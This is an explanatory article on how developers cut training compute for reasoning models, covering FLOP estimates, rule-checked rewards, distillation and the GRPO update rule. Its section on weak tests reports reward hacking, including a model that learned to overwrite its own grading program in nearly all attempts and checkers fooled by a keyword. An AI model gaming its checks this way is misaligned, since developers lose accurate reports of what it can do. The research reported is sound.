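# Compute-saving training methods for reasoning models and how they spread among developers

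## What reasoning models are and where their training compute goes

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, and published both the trained model and a description of its training. Most language models now on offer are reasoning models, according to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

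Training a reasoning model takes an enormous amount of computation, and developers have found several ways to reduce it. They can use less computation to grade the model's practice answers, simplify how they adjust the model afterwards, generate the practice answers faster, or build a network that does less work per word. They can also copy from a model that somebody has already trained. How much each method saves and how quickly competitors adopt it affect who can afford to build these models.

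### Tokens, parameters and a worked answer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. These pieces, called tokens, are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. English text has somewhat more tokens than words. The collection of web pages prepared for training in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens. To produce text, the program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 runs.

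Each time a model runs, it performs a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and training means adjusting them. Current models have billions of parameters.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A conventional model may print a number immediately, right or wrong. A reasoning model lists the primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19), adds them one at a time, writing down each running total, and puts the final answer, 77, in a box. A few lines of code can then extract the boxed number and compare it with the correct answer.

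On hard problems, a reasoning model can write out thousands of tokens of intermediate steps. "Reasoning" here refers to these written steps, and Raschka warns against taking the word to mean that the model reasons as people do. Longer reasoning increases training compute because each extra token requires another pass through the network.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

Developers train models in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. The Allen Institute for AI has released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can follow the whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

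In pre-training, the developer runs a large amount of text through the network in batches, adjusting the parameters after each batch so that the network gives the actual next token a higher probability. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and similar text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 or 100 billion more that taught it to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in answering questions.

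Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same training objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. For a reasoning model, these responses contain long worked solutions. The resulting model follows instructions and sets out its working in the expected form. The Olmo team then adds a round of training on pairs of better and worse responses.

Reinforcement learning requires problems but not written solutions. The model generates several attempts at each problem (usually called "rollouts" in the technical literature), each a complete answer with its reasoning. A program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. Because the model writes its own training text, the developer uses compute to generate that text as well as to train on it. When the score comes from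 a fixed rule, such as whether the answer matches a known one, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

This last stage depends heavily on the earlier ones, because if every attempt the model makes fails, there is no successful attempt for training to make more probable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, argued in its early-2025 analysis of R1 that most of the difficulty in making the method work was getting a strong, cheap base model.

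DeepSeek also tried skipping supervised fine-tuning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised its average score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote solutions that were hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 by first fine-tuning on thousands of worked examples, then applying reinforcement learning, and then doing a second round of both.

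The training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all training after the Olmo 3 base model at 45 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the pre-training text. The gap in elapsed time is much smaller. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the larger base model and about nine days on the later stages, including repeated runs.

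### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Two approximations cover most purposes:

- training: FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- generating text: FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The 2 is there because each token passing through the network costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, explains. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how a change in each parameter would have changed the error. That takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, and 2 plus 4 makes 6. Epoch AI applied the rule to DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (The 37 billion are the parameters that V3 uses for any one token, out of 671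 billion.)

Both rules leave out attention, the step in which the network relates each token to the ones before it. For the models in the GPT-3 paper, attention was usually under a tenth of the total compute. The omission matters more for reasoning models because they generate long texts, and attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. Epoch AI estimated that attention takes as much computation as everything else combined at around 5,000 tokens in V3 and around 50,000 in Meta's Llama 3 70B. For long attempts, 2 × parameters × tokens is therefore a lower bound.

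### An invented example

Take a model with 10 billion parameters and pre-train it on 5 trillion tokens. Then run 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Each step uses 100 problems, with 20 attempts at each problem, which makes 2 million attempts over the run. Let the average attempt be 10,000 tokens long, a realistic figure: Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report an average above that for Olmo 3. The attempts then add up to 20 billion tokens. (R1-Zero's training was larger, with 512 attempts in each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million.)

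| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10 billion × 5 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Generating the attempts | 2 × 10 billion × 20 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Scoring them by a rule | comparing short strings | close to zero |
| Updating the model on them | 6 × 10 billion × 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ |

The reinforcement learning takes 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half a percent of the pre-training compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, counting 8 FLOP per parameter per token, or 10 if the developer also runs a frozen earlier copy of the model over every attempt to keep the new version from drifting too far from it.

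The half-percent figure is not fixed. Ord points out in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning so fast because they started from a very low base. More important for judging savings, the FLOP count is a poor measure of how long the chips are busy. By the count above, updating takes three times as many FLOPs as generating, but in practice generating takes up most of the time.

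The two measures differ widely for Olmo 3. Morrison and colleagues report that the updating stage for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that is less than half a percent of the arithmetic in pre-training, much as in the invented example. Yet the reasoning-specific stages took 96,561 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), nearly 9 percent of the 1.12 million used for the base model and its first fine-tuning. Generating attempts used 87 percent of the energy in those stages, and the chips assigned to updating were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for attempts.

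Generating attempts is harder on the hardware than updating the model on them. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, explained in a lecture for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that each run of the network adds only one token to each answer, and that the chips must fetch the parameters from memory for each run. Unless the chips work on many answers at once, they spend much of their time fetching. During an update, they can process an attempt's tokens together because the attempt already exists.

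Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for this by assuming that pre-training uses 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak arithmetic rate and reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent, although their appendix gives 1 to 10 percent for reinforcement learning. The Olmo figures fit the appendix's range better, since they imply 1 to 2 percent for the reasoning-specific stages when only the tokens that reached the updating stage are counted.

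### Where a developer can save

Scoring takes almost no compute in the example only because a rule does it. If a second network of 10 billion parameters read and graded every attempt instead, it would add 2 × 10 billion × 20 billion, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, equal to a quarter of the example's reinforcement learning compute. The developer would also have to train the grader first.

Updating takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP if only one network is trained. Older methods also train a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward an unfinished attempt will earn. A critic of the same size would add at least another 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), needs no critic because it compares attempts at the same problem with one another.

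Generating attempts takes fewer FLOP than updating the model but more GPU-hours, so developers can economise on it in two ways. One is to shorten the attempts. Halving their length would halve the FLOP for both generation and updating, since both process the same tokens. The other is to keep the chips busier, which cuts GPU-hours without changing the FLOP count.

Every calculation in the table except the one for the scoring rule depends on how much compute the network uses per token. If only half of the 10 billion parameters were used for each token, pre-training would take 1.5 × 10²³ fewer FLOP, a saving nearly a hundred times the compute used by the entire reinforcement learning run. Mixture-of-experts networks such as DeepSeek-V3 save compute this way.

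A developer can also skip most of the reinforcement learning through distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on answers that another (the teacher) has written. Lambert treats this as the standard alternative to a large reinforcement learning run. Suppose the teacher also has 10 billion parameters and writes 100,000 worked answers of 10,000 tokens each. Writing the answers takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and training the student on them takes 6 × 10¹⁹, together one twentieth of the compute for the reinforcement learning run in the example. This total excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

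### Savings need a baseline

Compute efficiency is the performance a method yields per unit of training compute, and it is meaningful only in comparison with a stated alternative. A more efficient method reaches the same result with less compute, or a better result with the same compute. In the example, cutting the attempts per problem from 20 to 10 would halve the compute used for reinforcement learning, but whether this makes training more efficient depends on the final score. It would also reduce the example's total FLOP by only about a quarter of one percent.

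Published comparisons are seldom this clean. Ettinger and colleagues write that Olmo 3 Think comes close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Because the models are the same size, this implies roughly one-sixth of the training arithmetic. But in the team's own tests, the extended version, Olmo 3.1 Think, scores higher than Qwen 3 on the 2025 AIME (78.1 against 70.9) and lower on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (57.5 against 67.3). The two teams also used different data, so the factor of six cannot be attributed to any one training method.

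Shen and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on small models that solve chess puzzles. They fixed the total compute and varied the split between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in a single try. When models had sixteen tries to solve a puzzle, however, the larger ones gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, and using the same compute for more pre-training could do better. The best share for reinforcement learning also grew with the compute budget, from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at large ones for a model of 20 million parameters. These exact shares may not carry over to general language, which is very different from chess puzzles. Still, the experiment gives good reason to check which score and what scale any claimed saving is based on.

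## Rewards checked by rules

A rule-checked reward is a score that a program computes from a model's answer by a fixed procedure. The developer stores the correct answer or a set of tests to check against, and the program returns 1 if the model's answer passes and 0 if it fails. The form and length of the reasoning before the answer don't affect the score.

In the earlier example of adding the primes below 20, the program compares the boxed number with the stored answer, 77. An attempt that ends in a boxed 76 scores 0. A strict checker also gives 0 to an attempt that reaches 77 but never boxes it. Formulas need more care because the same value can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. When DeepSeek filtered R1-Zero's solutions for reuse, it used SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to compare such answers.

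*DeepSeek-R1* also contains a typical programming problem. Given a string of letters and a number k, the program must count the stretches of the string in which each letter present occurs exactly k times and neighbouring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. For "igigee" and k = 2, the answer is 3 (igig, ee and igigee). The checker runs the model's program on this input and on hidden ones, including strings of 10,000 letters on which a slow program exceeds the time limit. The attempt earns the reward if it prints the right number every time.

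### Two other ways to score an attempt

The older method uses a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs a number. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. A reward model can score a poem or a letter of apology, for which no stored answer exists. But its score only predicts what people prefer, and a model trained for long enough to raise that score tends to produce answers that score well without being good. DeepSeek gave this problem, called reward hacking, as a reason for not using a reward model on reasoning tasks.

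Developers can also score each step of the reasoning with a process reward model. In principle this catches attempts that make a mistake and still reach the right answer. However, the step scores come from another neural network, which has its own weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which 43 percent of the reward gained by training against a process reward model vanished once the responses were reworded, because the trained model had partly learned a style that scored well.

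### What the rule saves and what it costs

To train reward models for the part of R1's training that rules could not cover, DeepSeek assembled 66,000 preference pairs, each judged four times by its V3 model, and 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. The reward model for helpfulness had the same architecture as R1. Checking a mathematics answer against a stored one requires no such data or reward model, so the developer avoids running a second large network over every attempt. In the invented example above, running that network would have added a quarter to the compute for reinforcement learning.

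But the developer has to find problems that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 software bugs with tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their tests, so for 7,655 problems DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generate test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded the tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known incorrect ones.

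Running the tests also takes time. Programs written by a model have to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage. This needs no graphics memory, but it was slow enough that DeepSeek ran the checks while the model was generating further attempts. Tests for large software projects took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on such projects, and R1 improved little over V3 at this kind of work.

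Checkers also make mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject 7 to 14 percent of right ones, and around half on general science questions. Much of this depends on the checker's settings. Four configurations of common checkers accepted from 54 to 95 percent of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one but written differently. Rejecting a right answer wastes the compute used to produce it, and in one study correcting these rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

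### From Tülu 3 to R1-Zero

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3* (November 2024), an Allen Institute for AI report on further training of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They presented the method as a simplification of existing ones and noted that others had already used answer matching to train models in mathematics. Their contribution was to make the method one stage of a general training recipe, which they published with its code and data.

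The set-up used only 29,946 prompts. About 15,000 were school and competition mathematics, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a short function could test, such as a limit on length. A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned none. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6, and the average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model did not improve on GSM8K, where it already scored 93.5. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the rule-checked ones, the results were noisier and GSM8K scores were lower.

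Tülu 3 still used a reward model as the starting point for the critic. Training the reward model took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 520 for the 8-billion-parameter reinforcement learning run. Two months later, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which was trained without a reward model or a critic.

DeepSeek also skipped the worked examples and gave the base model each problem in a short template that asked for the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to using the tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. After step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the limit on each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the scores and the length of the attempts jumped. By the end, the average AIME score had risen 62 points to 77.9 percent, and taking the most common of 16 answers gave 86.7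 percent.

Several differences could explain why the same kind of reward added 62 points in R1-Zero and three in Tülu 3. The benchmarks differ, and DeepSeek's run and model were far larger. Lambert and colleagues also started from a model that had already gone through two rounds of training on good answers, while DeepSeek started from one that had barely learned to answer questions. Some of R1-Zero's gain must therefore come from skills that other developers teach by fine-tuning.

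The phrase "without worked examples" also applies only to this stage. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model was pre-trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this pre-training let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

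### Lucky answers, weak tests and tasks without an answer

Checking only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses. DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options, so a model that guessed at random would earn the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Training would then reinforce whatever reasoning came before the guess. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) proposes writing better wrong options rather than removing the options, so that flawed reasoning leads to a wrong choice.

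Models are less likely to get the right answer by luck when the answer is a number. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the correct attempts at GSM8K problems that their models solved less than 5 percent of the time, where lucky answers should be most common. The base model had at least one correct attempt with sound reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems, and the version trained by reinforcement learning had one on 23 of 25.

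Unlike answer checkers, tests for programs tend to err by accepting wrong work. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be incorrect but still passed the tests. Whether such flaws ruin training depends mostly on whether the model can learn to exploit them. In one experiment, researchers flipped the reward on 40 percent of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 76 percent with clean rewards. In another experiment, on arithmetic tasks, the checker accepted any response that contained the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a clean checker.

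Rule-based rewards fail worst when a model can edit its own test. In one study of programming problems, Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. It ended up doing this in 99.9 percent of attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the problems. Developers can fix such flaws once they find them, and one repair procedure fixed nine of eleven exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. But a model makes millions of attempts, so it may find a flaw before they do.

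Many tasks have no rule that can check the answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not reliably tell whether they were correct. One remedy is to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. But the program confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement matches the original problem.

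For writing and general helpfulness, DeepSeek went back to reward models, but used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage because longer use led to reward hacking. Other developers have a language model mark each response against a list of criteria. In a medical example from Gupta and Joshi, the share of a weak judge's newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. Using a language model as the judge also means running a second network, which rule-checked rewards avoid. Rule-checked rewards therefore save the most compute in mathematics and programming, and save less as developers move towards work that is harder to check.

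### Random rewards that raise scores

In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Its scores still rose, which made many published gains harder to interpret. Random rewards improved its score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), rewards for format alone, and even for incorrect answers, also produced significant gains. Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models improved little under such training or got worse. Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model.

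Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations. The first involves clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a cap of 20 percent, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach its cap of 1.08. Random updates therefore tend to favour what the model already does. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing something like code, which happens to work well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that random rewards under clipping mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

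The second explanation is contamination: the model saw the test problems in pre-training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark without problems seen in pre-training, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation is the strength of the model, based on the claims that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

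*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives some support to that last point. It trained an early version of OLMo 2 with coin-toss rewards on prompts with a string of random tokens in place of the question. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, the results were very different. The training prompts contained no mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from them. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

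More than one of these explanations could be true, and none is generally accepted. Under all of them, part of what looks like learning is a model shifting towards behaviour it already had. This is a problem for the research behind claims of low-compute training, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. A gain by a Qwen model on an old benchmark is weak evidence for a training method until somebody has run the same training with random rewards for comparison.

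### New ability or more reliable ability

Even when rewards are correct, a model that solves a problem more often after training may have learned something new, or it may have become more consistent at something it could already do. To tell the two apart, Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

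Suppose a base model solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 1 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. Its average chance of solving a problem in a single attempt has risen from 15.5 to 45 percent. If it gets 256 attempts at each problem and needs only one success, however, the average is 96 percent for the base model and only 50 percent for the trained model.

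Yue and colleagues found this pattern throughout when they compared Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other researchers had trained on mathematics using rule-checked rewards. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. In addition, the base models assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods make a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, but do not enable it to find new ones.

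Several replies followed. Liu and colleagues, in *ProRL* (2025), reported that much longer training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues (2026) showed that the comparison can change if an attempt counts only when both its answer and its reasoning are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the base model if the developer plans the order of the problems.

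Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. They then generated 1,024 attempts at every test question. BoxNet, in the last rows of the table, is a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets.

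| Model and benchmark | 1 attempt, before → after (%) | 1,024 attempts, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3, CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| Qwen3, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma 3, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

The AIME rows deserve little weight. Each year's set has only 30 questions, and the change in 2024 comes from two of them, one that the base model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and another that it had solved once. The change in 2025 also comes from two questions, one that the trained model solved 24 times and another that it solved once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would produce a correct answer about once in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues find that neither change is statistically significant.

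Single problems with large counts are better evidence, and they show both gains and losses. On one BoxNet problem, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. On one programming problem, Qwen went from 375 successes to none after training on mathematics and 5,000 coding problems, because every program it then wrote was too slow. After this training, it solved 60.5 percent of the programming problems within 1,024 attempts, down from 63.1 percent, although its success rate on a single attempt rose by 12 points.

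Cheng and colleagues also used a language model to sort 16 attempts per question, before and after training, by solution method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 percent of the trained model's attempts followed a method that was absent from the base model's 16. Some of these methods may be new, but 16 attempts are too few to tell. A method that the base model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from 16 attempts nearly half the time.

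Even 1,024 failures show only that the base model's success rate is probably below about 0.3 percent. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that training can widen or narrow coverage just by shifting probability among strategies the base model already has. The BoxNet results therefore refute the claim that training always narrows what a model can solve, but they don't show that training creates strategies the base model lacked. Still, an increase from under 0.3 percent to 73 percent is in practice a new ability for someone who wants an answer on the first try.

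### How much depends on the base model

If training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. However little compute its reinforcement learning used, a developer would still need a base model that already solves the hard problems now and then. It would have to pre-train that model itself, build on one that somebody else has released, or train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

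If long training can add abilities, reinforcement learning could replace some pre-training, and a weaker base model might be enough. There would still be a practical limit, because the method needs successes to learn from. With 16 attempts at a problem and a success rate of 1 percent, the chance of at least one success is 15 percent. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, it is 1.6 percent, so about 98 of every 100 problems would use up 16 attempts without producing a success to learn from. A base model that succeeds a tenth as often therefore needs about ten times as many attempts per success.

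*Tülu 3* compared two starting models, one with weaker scores than the other. Both reached the same level of reward on the training problems, but the stronger starting model usually did better on unseen test problems.

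## Updating the model by comparing its own attempts

A rule-checked reward is one number for a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. To train on it, the developer has to work out how much to raise or lower the probability of each token. The update should depend on how much better or worse the attempt did than expected, a difference researchers call the advantage. Strengthening every correct attempt regardless of this difference would be wasteful, since a model that solves a problem nine times in ten has little to learn from solving it again. GRPO saves compute by estimating the advantage without a critic.

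### What a critic does and what it costs

Before GRPO, the usual method was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO uses the critic's prediction of the final reward as the expected reward. In the earlier example of summing the primes below 20, the critic might predict 0.6 before the model has written anything, 0.9 after a correct list of primes, and 0.1 after a list that includes 9. PPO uses changes in the prediction to give each step its own advantage, so it can strengthen one part of an attempt and weaken another.

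The developer also has to train the critic. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which each round of training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and a target value. Judging half-finished reasoning is hard, and according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) the critic is typically as large as the model itself.

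By Lambert's count, PPO therefore keeps three sets of parameters in memory: the model, the critic, and a frozen reference copy of the model. GRPO needs only the model and the reference copy. At two bytes per parameter, a critic with 10 billion parameters takes 20 gigabytes, and training it takes several times more memory because the chips also store a gradient and running averages for every parameter. A critic the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 1.3 terabytes for its parameters alone. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the critic's memory use as the bottleneck that GRPO removes.

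In the invented example, a critic would raise the FLOP count of reinforcement learning by at least 75 percent. GPU-hours would rise by a smaller percentage, because most of the time goes into generating attempts, which doesn't involve the critic.

Critics are also less reliable when the reasoning is long. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes an unfinished attempt a poor guide to the final reward. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on the MATH competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings, but came close after DeepSeek raised one setting, λ, from 0.95 to 1.

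This setting controls how quickly later events lose influence on a token's advantage. At 0.95, an event 100 tokens later counts for 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 percent, of its full value. In an attempt of several thousand tokens, the final reward then has almost no direct effect on the early tokens, so their advantages depend on the critic's predictions along the way. At 1, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. PPO did best at 1, where it relies least on the critic. Since a well-tuned PPO reached nearly the same score as GRPO, the comparison suggests that GRPO's benefit is that it needs less memory, compute and tuning.

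Some developers still use critics. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes VAPO, a version of PPO that trains the critic beforehand and adjusts λ to the length of the attempt. VAPO outperformed methods without a critic, and ByteDance used it to train large models. A developer with enough memory may therefore find a good critic worth using.

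### The GRPO objective

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO, in which the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem serves as the expectation. Written out token by token, the quantity that each update tries to increase is:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βD

- G is the number of attempts at the problem. Attempt i is oᵢ, its length in tokens is |oᵢ|, and t counts the tokens.
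- Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token t, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the attempt.
- ε sets how far ρᵢₜ can move from 1 before clipping takes effect. The clip function replaces any value outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit.
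- D measures how far the model has moved from the reference copy, and β sets how heavily this counts. D is zero when the two models agree.

The two Σ signs and the fractions before them average over the tokens of each attempt, then over the attempts. Training also averages J over all the problems in a batch.

The ratio ρ is needed because developers usually make several updates from one round of attempts. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them into 16 batches of 512. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since it wrote the attempts. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues argued that an unlimited ratio could make updates too large, so the objective removes the incentive to push the ratio beyond the clipping range.

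D is the ratio of the reference copy's probability for an attempt to the current model's, minus the logarithm of that ratio, minus 1. If training has doubled the probability, D is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, a very weak restraint, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Standard PPO applies the corresponding penalty at every token and adds it up over the attempt. DeepSeek argues that this can discourage long answers, which a reasoning model needs.

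### Eight attempts, three of them correct

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and three are correct. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484.

| Attempts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three correct ones | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625 / 0.484 = 1.29 |
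| Each of the five wrong ones | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 / 0.484 = −0.77 |

The advantages add up to zero (3 × 1.29 = 5 × 0.77, apart from rounding), so training on the whole group makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gave one token in a correct attempt a probability of 0.50 when it wrote it. As updates raise the probability to 0.60, the ratio rises to 1.2 and the token's contribution to J rises from 1.29 to 1.55. Above 0.60 the contribution stays at 1.55, so raising the probability further adds nothing. For a token in a wrong attempt that also started at 0.50, lowering the probability stops increasing J at 0.40.

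The minimum in the formula matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of a token in a wrong attempt has risen from 0.50 to 0.75, its ratio is 1.5. Clipping alone would hold the token's contribution at −0.77 × 1.2, or −0.93, and the update would not correct the error. The minimum selects the lower value, −0.77 × 1.5 = −1.16, so the token still contributes to the update, which pushes its probability back down.

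GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a correct attempt first lists 9 as a prime and later removes it, GRPO strengthens the mistake as much as the correction. Over many attempts, mistakes should appear more often in incorrect attempts and so become less likely, but this takes more attempts than training with a reliable critic would.

The group also has to be large enough to give a useful average. Lambert notes that developers often use far more attempts per problem with GRPO than with methods that do not compare attempts. This need not increase the total number of attempts, because developers can use fewer problems in each batch. When Khatri and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and varied the group from 8 to 32 attempts, performance at a given amount of compute hardly changed.

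### Problems that teach nothing

If all eight attempts are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean (1 or 0), so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the term that ties the model to its reference copy still produces an update. The developer has therefore used compute to generate eight attempts whose rewards do nothing to improve the model.

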